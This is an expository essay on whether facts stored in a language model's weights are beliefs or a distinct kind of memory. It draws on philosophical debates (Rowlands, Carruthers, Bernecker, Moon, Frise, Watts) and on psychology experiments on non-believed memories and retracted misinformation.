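# Whether factual knowledge in language models is belief or a separate kind of memory

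## What semantic memory, belief and stored knowledge in a language model are

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Asked for the capital of Burkina Faso, a current model will answer "Ouagadougou", as will a person who has learned some African geography. Both have retained something, since the question didn't include the name. Psychologists call what the person retained semantic memory, the long-term memory for facts and meanings. Most people would also readily say that the person believes Ouagadougou is the capital, but the terms "semantic memory" and "belief" are harder to apply to the model.

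The example comes from Mark Rowlands's 2009 handbook chapter "Memory", where he uses it to argue that semantic memories are a kind of belief. Rowlands was writing about people, but if he is right, any language model that has semantic memory also has beliefs. Otherwise, a system could store facts without believing them, and a language model might be such a system.

### Three kinds of memory

The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished semantic from episodic memory in a 1972 chapter. In 1987, he traced the distinction to a 1971 conference in Pittsburgh, where three papers on how people understand language used the phrase "semantic memory", borrowed from an unpublished dissertation by M. Ross Quillian. Tulving thought the speakers were describing a different kind of memory from the one psychologists had been studying since the 1880s, so he named the kind psychologists had been studying "episodic".

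Tulving defined episodic memory as memory for personal events and their relations in time and space. He defined semantic memory as organised knowledge about words and other symbols, what they mean and refer to, and how they relate to one another. A traveller who remembers stepping off the plane at Ouagadougou has an episodic memory. Her knowledge that the city is the capital of Burkina Faso is semantic memory, which she could have without ever going there.

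Episodic and semantic memory cannot be separated entirely by whether they concern one's own past or the world at large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* entry gives the example of someone who visited the CN Tower as a child but knows of the visit only because his parents later told him about it. He remembers the visit semantically, even though it is part of his own past. According to *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, Tulving held from 1972 onward that the two kinds of memory depend on each other.

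Procedural memory is memory of how to do something, such as riding a bicycle. The usual grouping, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science follows, counts episodic and semantic memory as declarative, but not procedural memory. A memory is declarative if its owner can, at least in principle, consciously recall its content. Nobody knows how to apply that criterion to a language model, so the term "semantic memory", when applied to a model, refers to memory for facts and meanings and leaves open whether the model can consciously recall them.

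### Stored belief and occurrent belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines belief as the attitude people have when they take something to be the case. Philosophers use the word for attitudes much more ordinary than faith or conviction, such as people's beliefs that they have heads or that there is a mug on the desk. The thing believed is a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses in whatever language. A person can hope that the same proposition is true, or doubt it, instead of believing it.

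At any moment, a person is thinking about very few of their beliefs. Someone who learned at school that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso still believes it while asleep. This is a stored belief, which philosophers also call "standing" or, confusingly, "dispositional". The belief becomes occurrent when a quiz question brings it to mind, and is merely stored again once the person thinks about something else.

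A quick, correct answer doesn't show that a belief was already stored. Hardly anyone has ever considered whether Ronald McDonald was president of the United States, yet anyone would deny it at once. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which gives this example, calls this a "tacit belief". One can also say that the person had no such belief before being asked, only a disposition to believe, meaning a readiness to form the belief when the question came up. The name of a capital is a useful test case because nobody can work it out from other things they know. By contrast, a person or a model might well derive "Ouagadougou is not in Europe" on the spot.

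Philosophers disagree about what a stored belief is. Representationalists hold that a person who believes something has an inner representation with that content, ready for use in reasoning and planning. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and stores a representation of the fact in memory, and days later a video about molluscs brings it back to mind. Dispositionalists think that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in the right pattern of ways, and that the inner workings matter only incidentally. Suppose an alien of unknown construction lands, becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaves in every way as people do. It seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, whatever goes on inside his head.

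The pattern has to be broad. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, uses Gilbert Ryle's example of a person who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. That person says so without hesitation, agrees when others say it, objects when they deny it, and skates warily. Critics of dispositionalism reply that none of this behaviour follows from the belief alone. People who believe it will rain take umbrellas only if they also want to stay dry, and a Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to keep quiet. Later dispositionalists have mostly conceded the point and count private reactions, such as unspoken surprise or disapproval, as part of the pattern.

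The disagreement affects what each side would count as evidence that a machine has beliefs. A representationalist will look for evidence inside the network, while a dispositionalist will look for a wide sample of behaviour and care about the inside only so far as it explains that behaviour.

### How a language model retains a fact

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number. The model is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations determined by numbers called weights. A large model has billions of weights. For any sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software then picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again. The intermediate values the network computes are called activations. They vary with the input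 and do not outlast the session, while the weights stay the same from one question to the next.

Pre-training, the first of two stages in making a language model, starts with random weights and a vast quantity of text. At each position in the text, the network gives some probability *p* to the token that comes next. The penalty is −log₂ *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1, one bit when *p* is one half, and about ten bits when *p* is one in a thousand. The training procedure then slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. After enough texts in which "Ouagadougou" follows "the capital of Burkina Faso is", the network gives that name a high probability in that place. Nobody enters the fact as a record, so it takes experiments to find out how the network stores it. Because the penalty measures only how well the network predicts the text, learning a falsehood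 that many people have written down lowers it just as learning a fact does.

Post-training then continues to adjust the same weights, using sample conversations, ratings of the model's answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check. It aims to make the model answer helpfully and truthfully. After pre-training alone, a model might well follow a question about the capital of Burkina Faso with one about the capital of Mali, because lists of quiz questions look like that.

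A model can also get the capital's name from its context, which is the text in its input, including any instructions and its own earlier output. If the context includes an encyclopedia article on Burkina Faso, the model can take "Ouagadougou" from the article. If it includes a short story in which the government has moved to Bobo-Dioulasso, a competent model asked for the capital in the story will answer "Bobo-Dioulasso". The story does not change the weights, and in a new conversation the model will answer "Ouagadougou" again. Many commercial assistants run a web search and put the results into the context before the model answers, so a correct reply does not by itself show that the weights hold the fact. To find out what the weights hold, researchers have to ask with no document in the input.

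Engineers call the information a model stores in its weights "parametric memory". Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, define memory in general as a persistent state that is written during training or use, can be addressed later, and stably influences output. The weights hold parametric memory, and the activations and caches of a running session hold contextual memory. This definition works for engineering, but it does not address whether such memory is belief, since a model that had memorized a string of nonsense syllables would satisfy it.

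Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, use "parametric" more broadly, to include caches and activations. The narrower sense is more useful here, so "parametric knowledge" will mean factual information that a model can draw from its weights without a document in its input. "Knowledge" is used here as engineers use it, without implying that the model really knows anything or that it doesn't. Han and colleagues also warn that terms such as "episodic" and "semantic" help in comparing designs but are not evidence that a model's memory is cognitively equivalent to a human's.

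### Three readings of the same answer

There are, then, at least three things one might say about whatever lies behind the answer "Ouagadougou".

1. The stored fact is a belief. To retain it just is to take Ouagadougou to be the capital.
2. The stored fact is a memory state that can exist without belief. The link between the country and the name is on record, and whether anyone takes it to be true is a further matter.
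3. There is no stored fact, only an ability to produce the answer when the question comes.

The ability reading has precedents in philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wittgenstein suggested that remembering can sometimes amount to saying or doing something, without retrieving stored content. Philosophers of belief also often use the example of a chess computer whose programmers give it many specific strategies. As a result, it nearly always tries to get its queen out early, though no line of the program contains the rule "get the queen out early" or anything from which one could quickly derive it.

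The ability reading is different from dispositionalism. A dispositionalist can agree that there is no inner item with the content "Ouagadougou is the capital" and still hold that the person or model believes it, provided that the dispositions are broad enough. On the ability reading, they are not broad, and there is only the capacity to give the answer. So finding that a network contains no discrete record of a fact would not refute the claim that it believes that fact, except for a representationalist.

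One might hold that the person believes the fact, while the model has a bare memory of it, or only the ability. The difference matters to anyone who wants to correct or remove a fact in a model. If the fact is a belief, a correction should carry over to whatever follows from it. If it is a bare memory, it could change without affecting anything else. If the model has only an ability, there may be no single thing to find and delete.

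### Four marks of belief

Choosing among the readings requires a way to tell belief from mere retention. Philosophical accounts of belief suggest four marks: truth as the standard of correctness, commitment to the content, use in inference and action, and response to evidence. No single account requires all four, and the list is a working tool rather than a definition. A system can lack any of these marks and still retain the information.

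Philosophers known as normativists stress that truth is the standard of correctness for belief. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas a desire for something that is not so involves no error of the same kind. A person who memorises a list of word pairs such as bird/truck and stove/desk may recall almost none of them two weeks later, yet relearn the forgotten pairs more easily than she first learned them. The surviving memory trace gives her a head start in learning, but unlike a belief, it can't be true or false.

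Believing a proposition, unlike supposing or imagining it, involves commitment to its truth. Readers of Conan Doyle can remember for decades that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street without believing that he did, though they do believe the different proposition that he lived there in the stories. Commitment comes in degrees, which philosophers call credences and measure from 0 to 1. The probability that a language model gives to the next token after "the capital of Burkina Faso is" is primarily an estimate of how the text will continue, not of where the capital is, though it closely resembles a credence. It is less clear whether a person can know something without being committed to it. In *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel offer five examples in which, they think, a subject knows something without determinately believing it.

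Functionalists define mental states by their causes and effects, so they judge whether something is a belief mostly by how it is used. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* entry roughly lists the causal relations involved: beliefs arise from perception and inference, lead to intentions when combined with desires, and lead to sincere assertion in favourable conditions. Answering a quiz question involves only sincere assertion. A pupil who has learned the capitals of Africa by chanting them may correctly say "Burkina Faso, Ouagadougou" and still have no idea which city to write to when she wants to reach the country's government.

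People usually form beliefs because of evidence and revise them when evidence counts against them, and some philosophers hold that a believer must at least have the capacity to revise. Certain associations do not respond to evidence in this way. For example, a person may sincerely reject a racial stereotype and yet, in a timed sorting task, pair negative words with dark-skinned faces faster than with light-skinned ones. Tamar Gendler calls such automatic states "aliefs" to distinguish them from beliefs, which respond to evidence. Her classification is controversial. The requirement that beliefs respond to evidence is also controversial, because clinical delusions and some religious and political convictions resist evidence but otherwise work as beliefs do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes two responses, which are to drop the requirement or to put these states in a separate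 category. Critics of both argue that the capacity to revise is present but masked by something else, such as the need to protect one's self-image. If the critics are right, a genuine belief could stay unchanged in every test that anyone happened to run.

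## Philosophical arguments over whether semantic memory is belief

### Semantic memory as a kind of belief

Rowlands argues in only a few sentences of his chapter that semantic memory is belief. He first notes that a person can have either for years without thinking of it, so absence from consciousness doesn't distinguish them. He then notes that someone who said "I remember that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso, but I don't believe it" would seem to be contradicting himself. Rowlands thinks the most obvious explanation is that remembering the fact and believing it are the same thing.

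He doesn't claim that every belief is a memory. Someone who sees the cat on the mat believes that it is there, but she would sound very odd if she said she remembered that it is. Semantic memories are therefore only some of a person's beliefs, and the example suggests that they differ from the others because the person learned them earlier and has kept them.

Rowlands moves from "nobody remembers a fact without believing it" to "remembering the fact is believing it" without enough support. No one can be a widow without having married, but widowhood isn't a kind of marriage. Likewise, a person might have a memory state and a separate belief state that always occur together. Rowlands could fairly reply that one state is a simpler explanation than two, but then the conclusion depends on how the mind works, and not only on what sounds contradictory.

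Peter Carruthers (2025) starts from how the mind works. In *Belief, Judgment, and Knowledge*, a chapter of his book *Explaining Our Actions*, he argues that beliefs are mental representations that cause behaviour, and that the two main kinds are semantic memories and episodic memories. An earlier essay of his gives the example of someone who believes there is beer in the fridge. Her belief is a stored state built from the concepts BEER and FRIDGE. When it becomes active, it combines with a desire for beer and leads her to open the fridge, and it makes her surprised if the fridge is empty. The stored fact about Ouagadougou would work the same way for someone who wanted to write to the government of Burkina Faso.

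In *Belief and Knowledge*, his summary of the chapter, Carruthers counts both semantic and episodic memories as beliefs, but says they differ in their type of content and their role in the mind, and depend on partly separate brain networks.

Philosophers who write about belief usually have a different example in mind, such as a juror who weighs the evidence and decides that the defendant is guilty. Carruthers, building on work by Keith Frankish, argues that in many such cases the juror has formed an intention rather than a belief. In deciding that the defendant is guilty, she commits herself to thinking, reasoning and acting in future on the assumption that he is. A commitment to act in a certain way is an intention, whatever she calls it.

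Carruthers describes two ways the juror's commitment could later affect what she does. It might work directly, as intentions usually do. The foreman's call for a vote reminds her of what she resolved, and she votes to convict. In that case the state has the wrong "direction of fit" to be a belief, because a person should change a belief to match the world but change the world to match an intention. Alternatively, she might remember making up her mind, conclude that she believes the defendant is guilty, and vote to convict because she wants to be consistent. In that case she does have a belief, but it has the wrong content, because it is about what she believes rather than about whether the defendant is guilty.

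Carruthers argues that remembered facts, such as the name of a foreign capital, are real beliefs, while many considered verdicts are resolutions to behave as a believer would. This reverses the usual view, which treats a juror's verdict as the clearest case of belief because she has weighed the evidence and committed herself to a conclusion, and treats the name of the capital as merely remembered. The dispute is partly verbal, since Frankish still calls the verdicts beliefs. But the two states can conflict in practice. A barrister may resolve to reason and plan throughout a trial on the assumption that her client is innocent, while everything she remembers about the case leads her to expect the opposite.

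"Commitment" therefore has two senses. As one of the four marks of belief, it means taking a content to be true, whereas Carruthers uses it to mean a policy for the future. A person can take Ouagadougou to be the capital of Burkina Faso without ever having adopted a policy about it. Carruthers also doubts that commitment in the first sense comes in degrees. He thinks that what other philosophers describe as a belief held with 70 per cent confidence is a plain belief whose content includes a rough representation of how likely something is. He cites extensive evidence of such representations in almost every animal species studied.

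### Remembering without believing

In his book *Memory*, Sven Bernecker (2010) denies that propositional memory, which is remembering that something is the case, implies belief. He argues that what a person remembers must be true, but that she need not believe it or have any justification for believing it. She must represent the proposition now, and she would not do so if she had not represented it before. Her present attitude and its content need only resemble the earlier ones. People also represent things they merely imagine or doubt, so this link between past and present can exist without belief.

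In Bernecker's main example, a man suddenly has the thought that someone kidnapped him when he was a small boy. The thought doesn't connect with anything else he knows about his childhood, and kidnappings are rare, so he decides he imagined it. In fact it happened, and perhaps it was so terrifying that he can't let himself consider that it was real. Bernecker says the man's thought is a propositional memory. But the man doesn't believe it, because he thinks it is imaginary. If Bernecker has described the man correctly, people can remember things they don't believe.

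Bernecker also answers Rowlands. He thinks "I remember it, but I don't believe it" sounds incoherent only because someone says it. Anyone who claims to remember something shows that he is convinced of it, and adding "but I don't believe it" takes this back. The kidnapped man makes no such claim. "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds wrong for a similar reason, although it can be raining without the speaker knowing.

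Andrew Moon (2013), in *Remembering Entails Knowing*, replies to both points. He doesn't share the intuition that the kidnapped man remembers, and he thinks he can explain why others might. "Memory" can refer to a mental faculty, to a store, or to the state of remembering that something is so. The man's thought probably came from the faculty and the store, but it doesn't follow that he remembers that he was kidnapped. To test this, Moon imagines that Smith and Jones, who know about the kidnapping, overhear the man talking to a friend. When the man describes his recurring thought, Smith says that the man seems to remember. The man then adds that the idea is crazy and that he must have made it up, and Jones says that the man doesn't remember after all. Jones's remark seems true to Moon, but it would have seemed false if the man had said he believed the kidnapping really happened.

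Moon reports that nobody in his undergraduate class on memory shared Bernecker's intuition either. One class is weak evidence, but he also points out that several philosophers rejected an almost identical case when Norman Malcolm used it in the 1960s.

Moon challenges Bernecker's explanation of the incoherent sentence by putting it in the third person. It sounds just as inconsistent to say that Laura remembers the turning is on the left but doesn't believe it, even though the speaker makes no claim about his own memory. Moon considers the objection that this sounds odd only because people who remember things nearly always believe them, but replies that a broken pattern is surprising rather than inconsistent. If Jordan and Kristina go everywhere together, it is surprising to hear that Jordan came to the party without her, but no one would think the report contradictory.

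Moon's most substantial argument concerns what memory is for. It has two premises:

1. If someone remembers a fact, she can reason from it to further justified beliefs.
2. She can do that only if she believes the fact.

It follows that she remembers a fact only if she believes it. People seem to rely on the first premise when they say things like "If you'd remembered that the door was unlocked, you should have known that a robber could get in." As for the second, suppose the kidnapped man inferred from his stray thought that either he was a kidnap victim or his friend Brown is in Barcelona. The inference is valid, but he regards its only premise as a fantasy, so he would have no justification for the conclusion.

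A defender of Bernecker can instead reject the first premise, as Moon admits in a footnote. If the man does remember but can't reason from what he remembers, that premise is false. Moon leaves readers to decide whether the premise or the example is more plausible, so the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone already convinced by the kidnapping case. But it shows that Bernecker must accept that someone can remember something without being able to use it in reasoning at all.

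Bernecker has a stronger case against the claim that remembering requires justification. Someone learns that the Colosseum was complete by AD 80. Later, as a practical joke, her friends show her convincing but misleading evidence that the right date is AD 90. She still believes the original date, although she now has good reason to doubt it. Bernecker says that she no longer knows the date but still remembers it, while Moon says that she doesn't remember it either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* describes an awkward consequence of answers like Moon's: she has stopped remembering the date without forgetting anything, simply because she learned something new. But the example doesn't count against the claim that remembering requires belief, because she believes the original date the whole time.

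Sakuragi (2013) defends the view that remembering a fact is simply retaining knowledge of it, and argues that nobody can construct a clear counterexample. In a counterexample, someone would remember a fact without believing it, or while believing it without adequate warrant. Sakuragi examines the proposed cases of both types and concludes that none is clearly a case of remembering without knowing. This supports Moon less than it might seem to, because if intuitions about these cases are never clear, Moon's own intuition that the kidnapped man does not remember is weak evidence. The philosophers' cases are also invented, although psychologists have found memory without belief in the laboratory.

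Ben Sorgiovanni, in *The Role of Memory in Agential Self-Knowledge*, concedes that such cases exist. His example is a woman who, when asked to name the largest ocean, correctly recalls that it is the Pacific but distrusts her memory so much that she doesn't believe the answer. He is willing to say that she remembers, but he thinks her case is atypical and asks what happens in the typical one.

Sorgiovanni compares two models. On the testimony model, remembering a fact is like hearing it from someone else. The content comes to mind, and the person then has to accept or reject it. On the judgment model, remembering the fact already includes taking it to be true. Sorgiovanni holds that memory preserves both a content and the person's commitment to it.

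His argument concerns the reasons for which people believe things. Suppose a pupil believes that the speed of sound is 343 metres per second because her physics teacher told her so. Later she recalls the figure without thinking of the teacher, though she hasn't forgotten where she got it and has learned nothing relevant since. Her reason for believing it naturally seems to be, still, what the teacher said. On the testimony model, however, she forms her belief afresh when the figure comes to mind, so her reason must be that it came to mind, perhaps together with some confidence in her memory. She would then have replaced a good reason with a weaker one. Sorgiovanni proposes a norm that people should base their beliefs on what they reasonably take to be their strongest evidence, and on the testimony model she would violate it through an ordinary act of recall. If recalling the figure were better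 evidence than the teacher's word, she could strengthen her evidence just by remembering what she had learned, which he calls absurd.

This shows that the judgment model suits a rational creature. A norm can't settle whether human memory stores the commitment, because that is partly a question for psychology. Human recall might be less rational than Sorgiovanni supposes.

### Whether anything stays in storage

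Matthew Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, thinks psychologists have largely answered the question, and that memory stores no such commitment. He concludes that people have no stored beliefs if representationalism is true, that is, if believing something requires a special relation to a mental representation of it.

Philosophers describe the special relation as having the representation in one's "belief box". A representation is in the box if it tends to make the person think and act as if it were true. To store a belief, someone has to keep the representation and keep it in the box. Frise argues that memory usually fails to keep the representation and never keeps it in the box.

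Frise draws his evidence about the representation from research on how memories change. While taking something in, a person loses most of the detail and keeps a gist, interpreted in light of what she already knows. The content changes again when it enters long-term memory, and again whenever she retrieves and re-stores it. The wording of a question and her recent thoughts also help determine what she retrieves. People who study a list of words on a single theme often recall the theme word, although it wasn't on the list. People who have recently heard the name "Hickock" are more likely to give it, wrongly, as Buffalo Bill's surname. Frise concludes that memory is more like a factory than a storehouse, because it mostly stores fragments and other materials from which a person constructs the content when she needs it.

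Frise discusses the belief box using Carruthers's example of the beer in the fridge. Someone who once merely imagined beer in the fridge could have a stored state with exactly the same content as someone who saw it there. Psychologists think that memory doesn't record which of the two happened. A process called source monitoring infers this at retrieval from clues such as how detailed the memory is. Another process then produces a feeling of confidence or doubt, which also depends partly on the circumstances. The person is ready to go to the fridge only after both processes have finished, so the stored state isn't yet fit to guide action in the way that Carruthers's account requires.

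Frise argues that the state does not count as a belief just because it would guide action in the right circumstances. In the right circumstances, a person will also mistake something she once imagined for something that happened, and act on it. If that were enough for belief, she would already believe everything she had ever imagined and stored.

He also explains why people suppose their beliefs last. A child may think the light inside a refrigerator is always on, because it is on every time he opens the door. In the same way, a person finds that she believes a fact whenever she checks, and assumes that she believed it all along.

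Frise concedes that some representations may survive unchanged, such as those of well-memorised facts. He sets them aside because it would be odd if people had stored beliefs in only those facts. The concession matters a good deal here, because people memorise facts like the names of capital cities well. Most of his evidence also comes from memory for events and word lists, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the evidence for reconstruction is clearest for episodic memory. So his claim that the representations don't survive is much weaker for semantic memory than for memory in general. His claim about the belief box does not depend on it. Even if both memories survive unchanged, someone who read in a short story that Bobo-Dioulasso is the capital of Burkina Faso, and in an atlas that Ouagadougou is, still has to work out which is the real capital, and might do so only when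 asked.

The argument does not apply if dispositionalism is true. A person who isn't thinking about the phone in her pocket is still disposed to say that it is there, to feel sure of it, and to infer that she can call her husband. For a dispositionalist, these dispositions are enough for a stored belief, however memory handles representations. Frise does not take a side between the two theories.

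For representationalists, he offers a substitute called "D-belief". A person D-believes something if she is disposed to believe it, is disposed to think that she believed it before, and is not disposed to think that her latest attitude to it was something other than belief. Suppose a train passenger has just woken from a nap with his eyes still closed. He is disposed to form many beliefs about the landscape, since he need only look out of the window, but he doesn't D-believe any of them because they would strike him as new. The name of a capital he learned at school, however, would strike him as something he had believed for years.

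D-belief is still only a disposition to believe, and Robert Audi argued in his 1994 paper "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe" that a disposition to believe is not yet a belief. Sorgiovanni sets out one line of argument from the paper. Suppose, for instance, that a woman wonders whether the library is open today and can't decide. Later she reads that every public building in town is closed. It obviously follows that the library is closed, and she would say so at once if the question came up again. But it hasn't come up, she hasn't drawn the inference, and she is still carrying the books she hopes to return. She is disposed to agree that the library is closed, yet she doesn't behave like someone who believes it.

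Her behaviour before she was asked shows the difference, but her answer to a direct question wouldn't. If she had already held the belief, it would have led her to leave the books at home.

Frise reads Audi as treating memory as a kind of storehouse, which made it easy to distinguish a dispositional belief from a mere disposition to believe, since only the belief was already stored. If Frise is right about memory, a representationalist can't distinguish them this way and will have to count most of what people call their beliefs as dispositions to believe. A dispositionalist can still distinguish them by requiring a belief to involve a broader pattern of behaviour than a readiness to agree.

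Matthew Watts goes further than Frise, who accepts that memory stores information of some kind. Watts argues that semantic memory is a skill. On this view, a person who knows that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon has kept the ability to reconstruct that fact rather than a stored copy of it. Watts objects that supporters of the storage view suppose that some unconscious mechanism extracts general facts from particular experiences, but after decades of research they haven't demonstrated one or found where in the brain the facts are stored. Watts also argues that the storage view conflicts with the most widely accepted view of memory traces, on which the same network of neurons carries many traces at once and each new trace modifies the others, so information can't be kept in separate packets.

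Douglas Hintzman's computer model Minerva 2, an alternative dating from the 1980s, stored traces of individual experiences but no general knowledge. When a cue activated many similar traces at once, the model produced something general from them.

Watts explains reconstruction by comparing it with origami. Someone who has folded a paper crane once will fold the next one better because she keeps the technique, even though the paper is new. The wing and the neck don't exist until she has folded them, and Watts thinks the content of a semantic memory likewise doesn't exist until the person has constructed it. Sometimes this takes effort, as when a child counts up from one to find out what follows eleven. With practice it becomes a habit, and an adult who gives her own name doesn't notice herself recalling anything.

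The comparison is incomplete, because someone who reliably folds a paper crane and never a frog must have retained something that makes the difference, and so must someone who reliably answers "Ouagadougou" for Burkina Faso and "Bamako" for Mali. Watts could reply, perhaps correctly, that each person retains this in a skill and not as a stored sentence. But a skill that distinguishes one country's capital from another's carries information about both, which might be enough for some representationalists. His account also leaves open whether people believe the facts they reconstruct. A person who reconstructs a fact might still rely on it in everything she does, and a dispositionalist would then say that she believes it.

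### Whether semantic memory is a single kind

Philosophers who ask whether semantic memory is belief assume that it is distinct from episodic memory, but Sara Aronowitz, in *Semanticization Challenges the Episodic/Semantic Distinction*, doubts that the two are separate systems. She mainly criticizes philosophers who study episodic memory on its own, but her evidence is equally relevant to semantic memory.

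Semanticization is the tendency of memories to change from episodic to semantic over time. After a first visit to a baseball stadium, a person may remember where she parked and what she ate. After a year of working there, she knows the place thoroughly but can't remember where she sat yesterday. In one 302-day study that Aronowitz cites, participants gradually went from saying they "remembered" what they had learned to saying they "knew" it. Over the same period, brain activity shifted from the hippocampus, which is important for remembering events, towards the neocortex. Other brain-imaging studies found no fall in hippocampal activity for older memories, and one found a rise. Aronowitz concludes only that semanticization is a live possibility.

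Studies of brain damage have not clearly shown that semantic and episodic memory are separate systems. If some patients lost only semantic memory and others lost only episodic memory, each would have to be able to work without the other. Patients with semantic dementia and patients with amnesia from damage to the medial temporal lobe, the region that contains the hippocampus, seemed to be these two groups. But most or all patients with semantic dementia also have trouble remembering events, and there is evidence that this trouble worsens as they lose more facts. The amnesic patients also have serious difficulties with facts, unless their amnesia is mild. Aronowitz points out that this overlap may partly result from how memory is tested. Someone asked to explain why calico cats are always female might remember the day her mother told her, and so use episodic memory to answer a question about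 a fact.

Rowlands thinks the difference between episodic and semantic memory is one of degree. Someone who fell out of a tree at eight may at first relive the terror. As the experience fades, he is left knowing only that he fell, much as he knows his date of birth. This creates a difficulty for Rowlands's view. If semantic memories are beliefs, and episodic memories gradually become semantic, then either the episodic memory was a belief from the start or it became one by losing its detail. It would be strange if someone came to believe that he had fallen out of a tree because he could no longer picture it. Carruthers avoids the problem by counting both kinds of memory as beliefs. He still holds that they are distinct, though with overlapping origins, and Aronowitz's evidence counts somewhat against the distinction.

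Semanticization also matters to the dispute over storage, because a memory that turns from a scene into a fact changes in content. Bernecker can allow for this, because he requires only that the earlier and later contents be similar. Sorgiovanni's model fits the case less easily, since the pupil stays committed to the same figure throughout. A stadium worker who has come to know the opening hours from a hundred separate visits may never have judged what they were, so her memory may have no earlier commitment to preserve.

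### Which marks of belief each position requires

If Rowlands is right that semantic memories are beliefs, they must have whatever features beliefs must have. His argument depends mostly on commitment. Someone who says "I remember it, but I don't believe it" appears to commit to a claim and then withdraw that commitment. Carruthers requires that a belief be judged correct by whether it is true, and that it be used in action. He doesn't require the person to have weighed any evidence, and he thinks the resolution that may follow from weighing it is often an intention.

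Bernecker requires truth and a causal link with the past, but none of the other marks. The kidnapped man isn't committed to his thought and can't reason from it, and the woman who remembers the date of the Colosseum does so against her evidence. Moon requires all four. His conditions are stricter than those for belief, since a false or badly supported belief is still a belief, but on his view no one remembers what is false or what she has no good reason to believe. Sorgiovanni requires commitment in typical cases, with an exception for people like the woman who doubts her answer about the Pacific, and also requires a basis in evidence that the person keeps unless she has reason to change it.

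Frise thinks that whether semantic memory is belief depends on the theory of belief. A representationalist requires a belief to guide thought and action, and stored information does neither until the person retrieves and accepts it. A dispositionalist looks for the same marks of belief in how the person is disposed to think and act, and can find them even when she has nothing consciously in mind. Watts treats what a person retains as a skill, so he requires none of the four marks in it, because a skill is neither true nor false and nobody can be committed to it as they are to a claim. On his account, the marks could apply to the fact that the person reconstructs, or to the person who relies on that fact.

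## Human experiments in which memory and belief come apart

### Memories that people no longer believe

The psychologist Jean Piaget had a memory similar to that of Bernecker's fictional kidnapped man. Piaget vividly recalled someone trying to kidnap him when he was an infant. Thirteen years after the supposed attack, he learned that his nanny had made the story up. He no longer believed it, but he said he could still remember it happening.

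Psychologists use the term "non-believed memory" for a memory of an event that the person no longer believes happened. In 2010, Mazzoni, Scoboria and Harvey asked 1,593 undergraduates whether they had one, and nearly a quarter said that they did. *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* (Clark, Nash and colleagues, 2012) reports that these students most often gave up the belief because someone told them that the event hadn't happened. They still rated these memories much like ordinary ones for visual quality, emotional richness and the feeling of reliving the past. In *Memories people no longer believe in can still affect them*, 106 of 377 people reported such a memory. One remembered being chased by geese at an eighth birthday party, but suspected that the scene came from a television show.

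In *The role of belief in occurrence within autobiographical memory*, Scoboria, Jackson and colleagues (2014) measured belief separately from recollection, by which they meant re-experiencing an event, with its sights and feelings. They recruited 187 students who had a non-believed memory. Each student described that memory, a memory they did believe, and an event they believed had happened but couldn't recollect. The students then rated how sure they were that each event had occurred and how well they recollected it.

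Even for the believed memories, the two ratings had an estimated correlation of only 0.45, where 1 would mean that they always rise and fall together. For the non-believed memories, it was 0.30. Visual detail and a sense of reliving the event predicted recollection, while the event's plausibility mainly predicted belief. However, Scoboria and colleagues found that recollection of the non-believed memories exceeded belief by only 1.28 points on average, on scales of seven or eight points, so many of these students probably still half believed what they remembered.

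Clark and colleagues produced non-believed memories in the laboratory. Twenty participants watched a researcher perform 26 simple actions, such as saluting or rubbing the table, and copied each one on camera. After a participant left, the researcher filmed himself performing two more actions and edited the footage so that the participant seemed to be watching. Two days later the participant saw the video. Because participants had copied every action they watched, the video implied that they had also performed the two added ones. On a scale from 1 to 8, they rated their belief that they had performed the added actions at 5.93 on average and their memory of performing them at 5.78.

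About four hours later, the researchers told participants which clips were fake. Belief fell to 2.63, about the same as for actions that nobody had performed or suggested. Memory fell only to 3.73, still clearly higher than for those actions. So the correction removed the belief more completely than the memory. The sample was small, and participants always rated their memory before their belief in the first round, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

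These findings don't refute Rowlands's view that semantic memories are beliefs, because the memories involved are episodic. Piaget could still picture the scene after he stopped believing it had happened. He lost only the factual part of the memory, as one would expect if semantic memories are beliefs. The findings are harder for Carruthers to explain, because he counts episodic memories as beliefs too. He might reply that a scene the person rejects no longer functions as a memory and is closer to imagination.

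The findings also don't provide the case Bernecker needs. He and Moon agree that people can remember only what is true, so Piaget's apparent memory of a kidnapping attempt that never happened doesn't qualify. A better case would be someone who performed an action and remembers doing it but doesn't believe they did. After the debriefing, participants rated memory at least two points above belief for 5 per cent of the actions they had performed, but this was only two ratings out of forty, too few to distinguish from carelessness.

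### Reasoning from a report after its retraction

Experiments on the continued influence effect come closer to semantic memory, because they test what people retain about events they never witnessed. In a well-known version by Johnson and Seifert, participants read messages about an invented warehouse fire. An early message implies that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials there, and a later one corrects this. Participants then answer questions such as what could have caused the explosions. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* recounts that the false information can still affect their reasoning even when they demonstrably remember the correction.

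Researchers usually compare these participants with people who never read the correction and people who never read the false cause. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, those who read the correction typically rely on the false cause less than those who read no correction, but often more than those who never read the false cause.

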